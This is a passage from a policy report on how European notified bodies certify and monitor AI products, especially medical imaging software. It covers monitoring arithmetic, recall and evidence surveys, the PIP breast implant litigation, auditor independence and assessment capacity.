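Such a change affected Epic's first sepsis model in spring 2020. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that daily alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off. The researchers did not measure how many alerts were wrong, and some of the additional ones were probably right, because Covid-19 can itself lead to sepsis. But a hospital could no longer rely on an alert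 threshold it had chosen in 2019.

### How late monitoring finds a problem

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to follow a written plan for post-market monitoring. The July 2026 amendment replaced a compulsory template for this plan with guidance and a voluntary template. The Commission must publish both by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to biometrics.

How soon a hospital can notice a problem with its AI software depends on what it counts. Suppose the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, of which two show a collapsed lung, and the software flags 92% of these and 10% of the rest. The software then raises about 81 alarms a week. If a new scanner increases the false alarm rate to 15%, the weekly total rises to about 116. Staff who count alarms can see within a week that something is wrong, without checking any diagnoses.

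If sensitivity falls from 92% to 85% instead, the software raises only one alarm fewer each week, which nobody could distinguish from chance. To detect the fall, the hospital has to find the missed cases, so radiologists must read every X-ray carefully and someone must compare their findings with the software's. Even then, the hospital needs about 114 collapsed lungs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, if it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that sensitivity has fallen. Collecting that many cases takes eight weeks, during which the software misses about 17 of them instead of nine.

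A provider that combined data from 50 such hospitals would have enough cases in little more than a day if all of them had the problem. If sensitivity fell to 60% at only one of them, the combined figure would drop from 92% to 91.4%, and the provider could easily overlook the change. The provider therefore needs results for each hospital as well as the total, and it needs hospitals that are willing to send them.

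Surveillance audits usually come later. The medical devices law requires one at least every 12 months, and an unannounced audit at least once every five years. With yearly audits, a fault that appears at a random time would be present for six months on average before the next audit. At the hospital in the example, the fall to 85% would cause about 26 additional misses in that time. The auditor would then find the fault only if the company had collected the right data or the notified body retested the software. Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission's proposal would allow more remote audits and less frequent surveillance where justified. Remote audits need not be worse for software, since much of the evidence is already on a server, but less frequent audits would lengthen the time between a fault appearing and the next audit.

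Manufacturers must also report serious incidents. The usual deadline under the medical devices law is 15 days. According to Baker McKenzie, the proposal would extend this to 30 days for incidents that involve no death, no serious deterioration of health and no threat to public health. Recognising an incident may take much longer than either period. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung two days late may blame the delay on a busy night and never learn that the software had put the X-ray at the bottom of the list.

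### Certifying the organisation instead of the version

Some argue that for software that changes constantly, a notified body should certify the company and let it release new versions on its own responsibility. The assessment of Prof. Valmed took 18 months. A company that releases a new version every day would produce more than 500 in that time, more than any assessor could examine. The company sees the complaints and test results first, so a regulator might achieve more by ensuring that the company responds to them properly.

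In 2017 the FDA selected nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot programme in which it would assess a developer's general quality and then review its software less closely. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation. The pilot therefore did not settle whether excellent companies make reliably safe software.

The main objection is that good procedures do not guarantee a good product, and frequent releases make this problem worse. If a certified company issues 365 versions a year, five of them with a serious fault, an auditor who examines ten at random has about a 13% chance of picking at least one of the five. She could improve her chances by examining the largest changes first, but she would then be assessing versions again. A hospital would also find it harder to interpret a study like the one on Prof. Valmed, because the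 tested version might have been on sale for only a day.

Annex VII combines the two approaches, and a detailed change plan can connect them. The notified body then examines one version and the method the company will use to test later versions. This suits the X-ray company, which has a narrow task and can count its errors. It also avoids a new assessment for every retraining, as long as the company uses fresh test cases each time and the notified body checks some of the results.

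Certifying the organisation that makes the triage assistant would leave out the language model's supplier, which matters most. The notified body could audit how the triage company writes its instructions, chooses its test cases and responds to complaints. But the engineers who retrain the model work for the supplier, and the triage company can enforce only the duties set out in its contract with that supplier.

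## What certified medical AI shows about the review

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so notified bodies have no record under them. The largest group of AI products they have reviewed is medical software, and radiology is the best-documented part of that group. Researchers have counted the certified products and searched for published evidence that they work. In the United States, researchers have also studied which products manufacturers later recalled.

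### What a certificate asserts

A notified body that issues a certificate under the medical devices law states that the manufacturer's quality management system and the documentation it examined meet the legal requirements for the device's stated purpose. It does not state that the product is better than its competitors or that patients will live longer. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body examines only the files of representative devices, so a company with five similar class IIa products may get a certificate covering all five after an assessor has read one file.

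Some AI products carry a CE mark without having been reviewed by a notified body. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, surveyed 100 CE-marked AI products on sale in 2020. They found 32 in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, and 53 in class IIa, and could not establish the class of the other 15. Similar products, including programs that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, were in different classes, so a hospital could choose between two programs for the same job when only one had been reviewed by an outside body.

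Those products reached the market under an older directive. The current law has applied since May 2021 and puts most such software in class IIa or higher, but transitional rules let older products stay on sale. In *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) examined 16 CE-marked programs available in January 2025 that analyse lung nodules (small spots that may be early cancers). Ten were certified under the current law and six still relied on the directive, two of them in class I.

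### What hospitals can read about the products

Van Leeuwen and colleagues found their 100 products through the exhibitor lists of two large radiology congresses, online marketplaces and news reports. They asked the vendors for certificates or declarations because no public database existed. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for each product and company name, checked vendors' websites and asked vendors for papers. They counted a paper only if it tested the product on data not used to train it.

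*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) updated the survey with products listed in March 2023 on the Health AI Register, a public catalogue.

| | 2020 survey | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with a peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers analysed | 237 | 421 new ones |
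| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers that went beyond accuracy | 22% | 24% |

A paper counts as going "beyond accuracy" if it tests whether radiologists diagnose better with the software, whether treatment changes, whether patients do better or whether the health service saves money. The share of papers on patient outcomes is therefore at most 24%. The classification also involves some judgement, since van Leeuwen and colleagues originally put 27% of the same early papers in this group, not 22%.

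Antonissen and colleagues surveyed the published evidence for 16 lung nodule software products and found 60 studies. Of these, 15 looked at radiologists' diagnoses, one at treatment decisions and none at patient outcomes or costs. Only four tested the AI prospectively, and 27 were independent of the vendor. Six of the products had no published study.

Not every product needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that evidence of accuracy may be enough for software that only measures something a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand, and that further studies might only raise its price. But accuracy alone is not enough for software sold for cancer screening, because finding more nodules can also lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

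The rise from 36% to 66% is partly because products had been on the market longer. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. Much of the evidence evidently appeared after the products had gone on sale, so hospitals buying in 2023 could consult papers that were not available to those that bought in 2020. Products that left the market also dropped out of the comparison, and they may have had less evidence than those that remained.

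Not all the products without a paper in the first survey were self-certified. Even if all 36 products with a paper had been in class IIa, 17 of the 53 class IIa products would have had none. Notified bodies had therefore reviewed at least 17 products for which a hospital could find no peer-reviewed study.

The market has grown since. *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, a review from May 2026, reports 265 products on the Health AI Register. The two surveys used stricter criteria than the register, so 265 is not directly comparable with 173, and it comes without a new count of the evidence.

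### Products tested on the same images

A direct comparison of products can tell a hospital more than the number of papers about them. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) reports a test of two commercial programs on 1,707 chest X-rays, each paired with a CT scan taken within two weeks. One program detected more of the fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms for these findings. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably prefer the second, even though it is less sensitive.

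Sensitivity also depends on which abnormalities are counted. The CT scans revealed 3,573, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them (55%) on the X-rays, and the researchers calculated sensitivity from those 1,981. A program that found 90% of them and none of the others would have found about half of all the abnormalities on the CT scans. The restriction is fair to the software, which cannot be expected to find what the image does not show, but a patient might take "90% sensitivity" to mean that the program finds 90% of all abnormalities.

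*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pools the results of tests conducted independently of the developers. The commercial products had a combined sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 93%. C-Spine's sensitivity averaged 75% over four studies, and HealthVCF's averaged 80%. The two figures can't be used to rank the products because they look for different kinds of fracture, and the margins of error are more than ten points in at least one direction.

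A sensitivity of 77% does not prove that the review failed, because the law sets no minimum, and software that catches a few fractures a tired doctor would have overlooked can be useful even if it misses many others. It would be more worrying if the manufacturer had claimed 92% in its file and an assessor could have discovered the error. Researchers could check this only by comparing the independent result with the file, which they normally cannot see.

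### How AI devices reach the American market

American data on recalls are easier to study, but they come from a different kind of review, in which a public authority, the FDA, decides whether a device may be sold. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) analysed all 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026 and found that 96.2% had gone through a route called 510(k).

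Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only 40 authorisations on the list were De Novo and 21 were premarket approvals.

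A De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo devices had created categories in which the FDA then cleared 181 further devices through 510(k). Using a predicate saves a lot of repeated work when the products are alike. But if the evidence for the first device was limited, later manufacturers can rely on it without supplying what was missing.

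The 510(k) route does not require a prospective test on people, and the clinical evaluation required by European law often does not either. But a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system before issuing a certificate, which the FDA does not normally do before a 510(k) clearance. The FDA, however, reviews each submission and is not a contractor that the manufacturer chooses and pays. American recall rates therefore cannot be used to judge European notified bodies. They are still relevant to Europe, since 51 of the 100 products in the 2020 survey also had FDA clearance.

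Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of the devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of these trials had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The title slightly overstates the finding, because the researchers took the registrations from links on the FDA's summary pages and searched PubMed automatically, so they could have missed trials that someone else ran after clearance. Even if they missed nine out of ten such trials, about 30 of the 1,357 devices would have had one.

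### Which devices manufacturers recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. An American recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the product in use.

The researchers counted each combination of a device and a recall number as one recall event, so the 60 devices accounted for 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 events, delays or loss of function 44, physical hazards 14 and biochemical hazards 13. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two, and under 1% a year after that.

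After Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, clearance period and type of company, devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The type of company made an even bigger difference. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that they sell more copies, so more users run into each fault.

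A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), got a lower count. Of the 903 devices it analysed up to August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8%. The three months between the two cut-off dates probably do not explain the whole difference, so the result may also depend on how researchers match recalls with devices.

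| Devices in the 2026 study | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but it is much less firmly established than the first study suggests. Before adjustment for other characteristics, devices without a study have three times the recall risk. Hardware makes a bigger difference, however, and a scanner with an AI function can need a recall because of a loose cable. When Ren and colleagues took the other characteristics into account, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference. They still list missing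 information among the important factors because they accepted an 80% probability of a higher risk as sufficient.

Reports of problems with how people used a device, or of use the manufacturer did not expect, were another warning sign. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. A test on stored images would be unlikely to expose these problems, which nurses in Thailand encountered with software for diabetic eye disease.

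Ren and colleagues also searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, including Britain and Switzerland, for manufacturers' safety notices. They found 179 separate notices about 39 of the 903 devices. These figures do not give a European failure rate, because the list contains only devices authorised in the United States, and some may never have been sold in Europe.

### Why neither record grades the reviewers

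European manufacturers must give the notified body clinical evidence but need not publish it. When a survey finds no paper about a product, the confidential file may still contain a good test on 5,000 patients, or a poor one. The surveys accurately describe what a hospital can find out for itself, but they don't show how careful the notified body was. They can also miss papers if a company has renamed its product since the study.

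A faulty product is recalled only if someone notices the fault. Suppose two programs share a fault that causes one serious error in 10,000 scans. The first program reads a million scans a year and makes about 100 such errors, so somebody will probably notice. The second reads 5,000 scans a year and will probably make none. After a year, the first is more likely to have been recalled, even though both have the same fault. A company that investigates every complaint will also recall more products than one that ignores complaints.

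According to Antonissen and colleagues, 44 new radiology AI products entered the European market in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only four in 2022. They think waning investor interest and the stricter law both contributed. The fall is ambiguous evidence about the review, because it would look much the same whether notified bodies had stopped bad products or had only taken longer to review all of them.

A better test of the review would compare products that went through it with similar products that did not. This was possible in Europe in 2020, when some programs were sold in class I, without review, and others for the same task in class IIa, with review. Researchers could have run both groups on the same 2,000 scans and checked whether the reviewed programs did better. The comparison would have been imperfect, because more careful companies might have chosen the higher class.

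Knowing what changed during the review would be more informative still. A notified body may have made one company repeat its test on patients from a second hospital and persuaded another to drop a claim about use in children. If assessors often do this, the review is very useful even when no product fails. The evidence is in their correspondence with manufacturers, which is confidential.

### What EUDAMED makes public

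Registration in EUDAMED, the European database of medical devices, was largely voluntary for years. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined 14 class IIb radiology products. Those without an entry included a program that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings.

Four parts of the EUDAMED database have been compulsory since 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), an announcement by the Irish regulator, HPRA. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies with their certificates, and market surveillance. Only authorities can use the market surveillance part, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025) by the Austrian regulator, BASG. The deadline for registering older devices was 28 November 2026, according to DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*.

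The hospital should therefore be able to look up the X-ray software's manufacturer, risk class and certificate. The law also makes refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates public, so researchers may eventually be able to count them. TÜV NORD lists two further parts of EUDAMED, for clinical investigations and for incidents after the sale, but neither is among the four that are now compulsory. The hospital will not find in the database how many collapsed lungs were in the test set, or how many the software missed.

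*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 databases around the world as they stood in May 2025. Most had no label for devices that contain AI, so researchers had to start from products they already knew and search for similar ones. Few regulators published anything about the clinical studies manufacturers had submitted. The FDA and its Japanese counterpart did, though in varying detail.

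Notified bodies also have trouble with access. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a trade group has asked the authorities to let notified bodies use EUDAMED so that they can focus their oversight on the riskiest products, as the proposed reform of the medical devices law envisages.

### Whether to publish summaries

Ong and colleagues argue that manufacturers should provide all available evidence on the performance and safety of these products, because health systems pay for them, clinicians use them and patients depend on them. They would prefer the law to require this disclosure rather than leave it voluntary. The usual objection is that the evidence is commercially sensitive.

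That is a good reason to keep source code and model parameters secret, but a weak reason to hide test results. For the X-ray software, one page could list the number of patients and hospitals, the types of scanner, who labelled the images, the alarm threshold, and the sensitivity and false alarm rate for each important group. Hospitals could check from that page whether the test had included patients lying down, and competitors could not use it to copy the software.

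European law already requires manufacturers of implants and class III devices to write a similar document, the summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body checks and the public can read. Most radiology software is in class IIa or IIb, so this duty does not apply to it. Extending the duty to diagnostic AI would not require a new kind of document.

Japan's experience suggests that companies can tolerate more openness. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) covers 20 approved products and records the study designs that supported their approval. For a Siemens program that marks possible lung nodules, for example, the public can learn that the company tested both the software alone and doctors working with it.

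Publishing summaries would cost small companies relatively more, and some manufacturers would present their results as flatteringly as they could. An assessor who has seen the whole file could prevent the worst of this by refusing a summary that left out the hospital with the worst results. Publication also would not create evidence that nobody had collected. The FDA publishes summaries, and 218 of the 903 American devices still had no clinical performance study. But Ren and colleagues could count those devices because the summaries are public.

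## Whether an assessor paid by the provider can be independent

The company whose file an assessor reads chose her employer, pays its invoices and will need a new certificate within five years.

### Independence, impartiality and competence

*Article 31* of the AI Act sets separate requirements for a notified body's independence, impartiality and competence, according to the AI Act Service Desk's official online version of the amended law.

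A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do other work, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their judgement. An authority can check most of this from contracts, share registers and CVs.

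An impartial assessor reaches the same verdict on the same evidence whether it comes from her employer's largest client or from a start-up she has never heard of. Article 31 requires procedures to safeguard impartiality, but procedures are easier to inspect than verdicts. An authority could measure impartiality by sending the same file to several assessors under different company names.

Competence is the ability to find the fault. The notified body needs permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements, and who can judge the work of any subcontractor. A retired judge with no stake in the X-ray company might be independent and impartial but still not notice that 200 test images came from patients in the training data. An engineer who helped build the software could find the overlap in an hour, but would have a reason to avoid looking for it.

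Under Article 31, a notified body can be independent even though the provider pays it. Otherwise, every private notified body would fail the requirement. The fee is still a threat to impartiality. The EU's 2008 template for product laws prohibits tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. Article 31 is weaker because it lacks this explicit rule, although an authority could derive it from the general duty of impartiality.

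The 2026 amendment temporarily lets bodies that already assess products assess the AI in them without a separate designation under the AI Act. This is conditional on an earlier check of their independence, competence and compliance with the consultancy ban. The condition does not mention the paragraph on impartiality, but the product laws have their own rules on impartiality, so the omission may matter little in practice.

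### The argument from the fee

The case against paid assessors is that the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so a strict body will lose clients to a lenient one. If a lenient body makes a mistake, it will surface years later and do the body little harm. A body that wants to stay in business will therefore tend to be lenient.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body in most cases, with the main exception being biometric systems used by police. The provider normally owes the fee whether or not it gets the certificate, so the temptation to be lenient comes from the prospect of later work, such as surveillance audits, certificate renewals and assessments of the provider's other products.

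It is less certain that strict bodies lose clients. A provider is not allowed to apply to two bodies at once, and under Article 45 of the AI Act a notified body must tell the others when it refuses a certificate. A provider that expects a refusal could still withdraw its application and try elsewhere. This is easier when more bodies have room for new clients, and a body with a waiting list can replace any clients it loses by being strict. Buyers put little pressure on bodies to be strict. A hospital, for example, sees the body's four-digit number on the start screen but has no way to tell whether that body is strict or lenient.

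The best-documented evidence on how late mistakes surface, and what they cost, comes from breast implants.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 women in France were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed by October 2018.

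PIP engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, approved it in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After EU law moved breast implants into class III, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which specified a silicone gel made by Nusil, and issued a certificate in March 2004.

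From October 2002, PIP filled implants with an unapproved gel. Its employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*.

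The French courts, which had evidence from a criminal investigation, found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The two accounts are compatible if the auditors looked at how PIP ordered materials but ignored how much it ordered. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of the other gel from its database but left the Nusil records untouched, so an auditor could have detected the fraud by comparing Nusil purchases with the number of implants made, and confirmed the discrepancy by asking the supplier.

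An assessor can make a similar comparison for software. If the X-ray company reports a test on 5,000 images but its hospital contracts cover only 3,000, the assessor should ask where the other 2,000 came from.

Inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered the unapproved gel on 16 and 17 March 2010, almost seven and a half years after PIP began using it. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, so women who wanted compensation had to seek it from someone else. A court eventually convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

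### What the Court of Justice decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices law of the time required.

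The judges held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It did have to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could remain in force. They also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether a patient could claim damages from a careless body. The requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance did not by itself give her that right. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

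The duty to be alert begins only when there is evidence of a problem. An auditor who examines very little will therefore rarely find evidence that requires them to look further.

### The French litigation

French courts, working from the same facts, took ten years to agree on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable and awarded each claimant €3,000, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to return the money. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV Rheinland's defence that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal because the appeal judges had not asked whether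 PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch.

In a separate group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. It found that checking the gel purchases would have led to unannounced inspections, which would necessarily have exposed the fraud. Three months later, the Paris appeal court also held the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

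On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It treated the missing gel purchases as the kind of evidence that obliges a notified body to act. It also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that had carried out audits as a subcontractor. But it found a contradiction in the Aix judgment, which held both companies responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. It sent the remaining questions, including compensation, to the appeal court in Lyon.

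The mistake did surface late, but it is harder to say whether it cost the notified body little. In another case, 13 victims won between about €7,000 and €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). TÜV Rheinland faced more than 8,500 opposing parties in one of the 2023 cases. If 8,500 people received that average, the total would be about €141 million, far more than a notified body could earn by auditing one implant maker. But an insurer may pay part of it, and the manager who wanted to keep the client in 2004 may have retired before any court awards the money.

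Liability is also likely to be a weaker check on notified bodies when the product is AI. A surgeon who removes a PIP implant can have the gel analysed, but a patient whose collapsed lung went unnoticed for two days would have to show that the software missed it, that a radiologist would otherwise have found it sooner, and that a careful notified body would have refused the certificate. A rejected job applicant has no notified body to sue, because notified bodies don't assess hiring systems.

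### The certifiers' reply

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland describes itself as a victim of PIP's fraud and says that a criminal court agreed. In the French case, it argued that professional standards call for periodic audits and samples, and that nobody reconciles a manufacturer's accounts without a reason for suspicion. To check the gel, it argued, auditors would have had to identify one product among many raw materials, estimate how much PIP needed and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that complaints gave no warning, because the implants' rupture rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makes, and rose only at the end of 2009.

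Some of this is fair, since auditors cannot reconcile every material at every factory and a determined fraudster can deceive an honest auditor. But the complexity argument is weak for 2004, when the amount purchased was zero. The low rupture rate also counts against the industry, because it shows that an assessor cannot wait for complaints.

Certifiers can also point out that a notified body depends on its designation and would be foolish to risk its whole business for one client. That should deter open dishonesty, but it does less to stop an assessor from asking four questions when she should ask ten, because an authority would find it hard to prove that she did anything wrong.

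The PIP case proves that TÜV Rheinland was careless, but it cannot show that being paid by the manufacturer was the reason. A salaried civil servant who announced every visit would also have missed the unapproved gel. Testing whether the fee matters requires changing who pays the assessor and comparing the results.

### An experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group still chose and paid their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors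 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% exceeded it when the measurements were repeated. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories responded by polluting less, on average by about a fifth of the typical spread between factories (0.21 standard deviations).

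This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both what the auditor reports and how companies behave, but weaker evidence for any single reform, because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together. Repeat measurements might have produced much of the improvement even if the factories had continued to pay the auditors.

For AI, the result applies best to claims that a second person can measure again, such as the X-ray software's 460 out of 500. Judgements can't be checked this way, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether data are "sufficiently representative", and a lenient assessor can pass off leniency as honest disagreement. European notified bodies also face accreditation, insurance and lawsuits, so we should not expect more than half of their approvals to be false.

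Random assignment is also harder for AI systems. Any qualified technician can measure smoke from a chimney, but few assessors understand both chest X-rays and machine learning. If an authority drew lots among all notified bodies, assessments might become more impartial but less competent.

### What the rules changed after PIP

The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in September 2013, and the current medical devices law makes them compulsory. The notified body must test a sample of devices during the visit. For class III devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of purchased materials match the number of finished devices, which nobody did at PIP. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, but the manufacturer can stay with the same notified body for decades.

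The law also changed how authorities examine notified bodies. Before a body can assess medical devices, experts from the Commission and other member states now assess it jointly with the national authority. This makes it harder for one lenient country to approve a weak body, but it does not change the body's relationship with its clients.

The AI Act's own procedure is less strict on both points. Annex VII requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones, and the national authority examines the notified body without a joint team. The medical rules still apply to the X-ray software, but not to a face recognition system. This is a pity, because a surprise check on software is cheap. An assessor could ask a customer for the installed version and run it on known cases before the provider heard about it.

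### Separating the client from the choice

Accreditation mainly addresses competence. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the standards also cover impartiality, and that a body which meets the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements for notified bodies. But an accreditor sees the body's procedures and some of its files, and will notice leniency only by redoing part of the work. Accreditation does avoid one conflict of interest, because a certifier normally has to use its own country's accreditation body and so cannot choose its own accreditor.

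The consultancy ban removes a more obvious temptation, since a body paid to design the X-ray company's test plan would be unlikely to find the plan inadequate. The ban does not address repeat business from assessments, which is the client's main source of influence over the notified body.

With a public pool, every provider would pay a set fee into a fund, and an authority would choose an assessor from the bodies designated for that kind of system. A body would then lose no future work by giving a strict verdict. But providers could not pick a specialist or keep an assessor who already knows their product, and a slow authority could add months to the process.

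Repeat assessments could be cheaper. Suppose that going easy on the X-ray company would secure €200,000 in fees over five years, and that losing its designation would cost the notified body €10 million. If a second assessor always recognised an unjustified approval, an authority would have to re-examine just over 2% of files to make leniency unprofitable. If the assessor recognised only one in four, the authority would have to re-examine just over 8%. These figures hold only if the authority would withdraw the designation, which is doubtful if hundreds of other providers depend on the same body.

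The amendment partly protects the assessor's independence for the systems that the AI Office supervises, since the Commission assigns those assessments and can withdraw them. The provider's direct payment to the notified body may do little harm, because a provider that cannot choose the body cannot reward it with the next assessment. The provider could still reward the body with other work, such as certifying its data centres or management system, so the Commission would need to look at everything the body sells to the provider.

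### Testing by a public laboratory

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has evaluated face recognition for many years. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs they have not seen and names each developer in the published results. The developer doesn't choose the tester and pays no fee. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported on 189 algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, a finding a company could easily have left out of its own documentation.

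Central testing suits biometrics particularly well, because the correct answers are known and one large collection of photographs can serve every developer. A public collection of chest X-rays would be possible but expensive, since radiologists would have to label it carefully and replace images as companies learned to recognise them. There is no agreed set of correct answers for a hiring tool.

NIST tests only the algorithm. It does not certify products, and it does not audit how the developer handles complaints or releases new versions. A notified body would still have to do that work, and would also have to confirm that the provider sells the same algorithm it sent to the laboratory, for example by comparing the two files' hashes.

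## Whether there are enough competent notified bodies

A provider can use only a notified body that is designated for the provider's kind of system and has an assessor available to read the provider's file. The number of notified bodies in Europe is therefore a poor guide to how many AI systems they can assess.

### What capacity consists of

Capacity for a given kind of system is the number of files that notified bodies can complete in a year. It equals the number of designated bodies, times the share whose scope covers the system, times the number of qualified assessors in each, times the files each assessor completes in a year. Suppose 20 bodies hold AI Act designations and 30% of them may assess medical software that reads images. If each of these six bodies employs 20 qualified assessors, who complete an average of 1.5 files a year, their combined capacity is 180 files. Ten more bodies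 that assess only toys would not help the X-ray company, because they could not assess its software.

The multiplication also works only if any assessor can do any part of the work. Assessing the X-ray software requires someone who understands machine learning, someone with clinical knowledge and someone who can audit a company. If each of the six bodies has only two machine learning specialists, and each specialist can review ten files a year, the six bodies together can finish only 120 files a year.

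### How a certifier becomes a notified body

A certifier usually starts by getting accredited. For the AI Act's own procedure, the preferred standard is EN ISO/IEC 17065, though Jacobs and colleagues point out that this preference is not legally binding. For some procedures in the product laws, where the assessor mainly audits a quality system, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the management-system standard and also wants proof that the auditors know the product.

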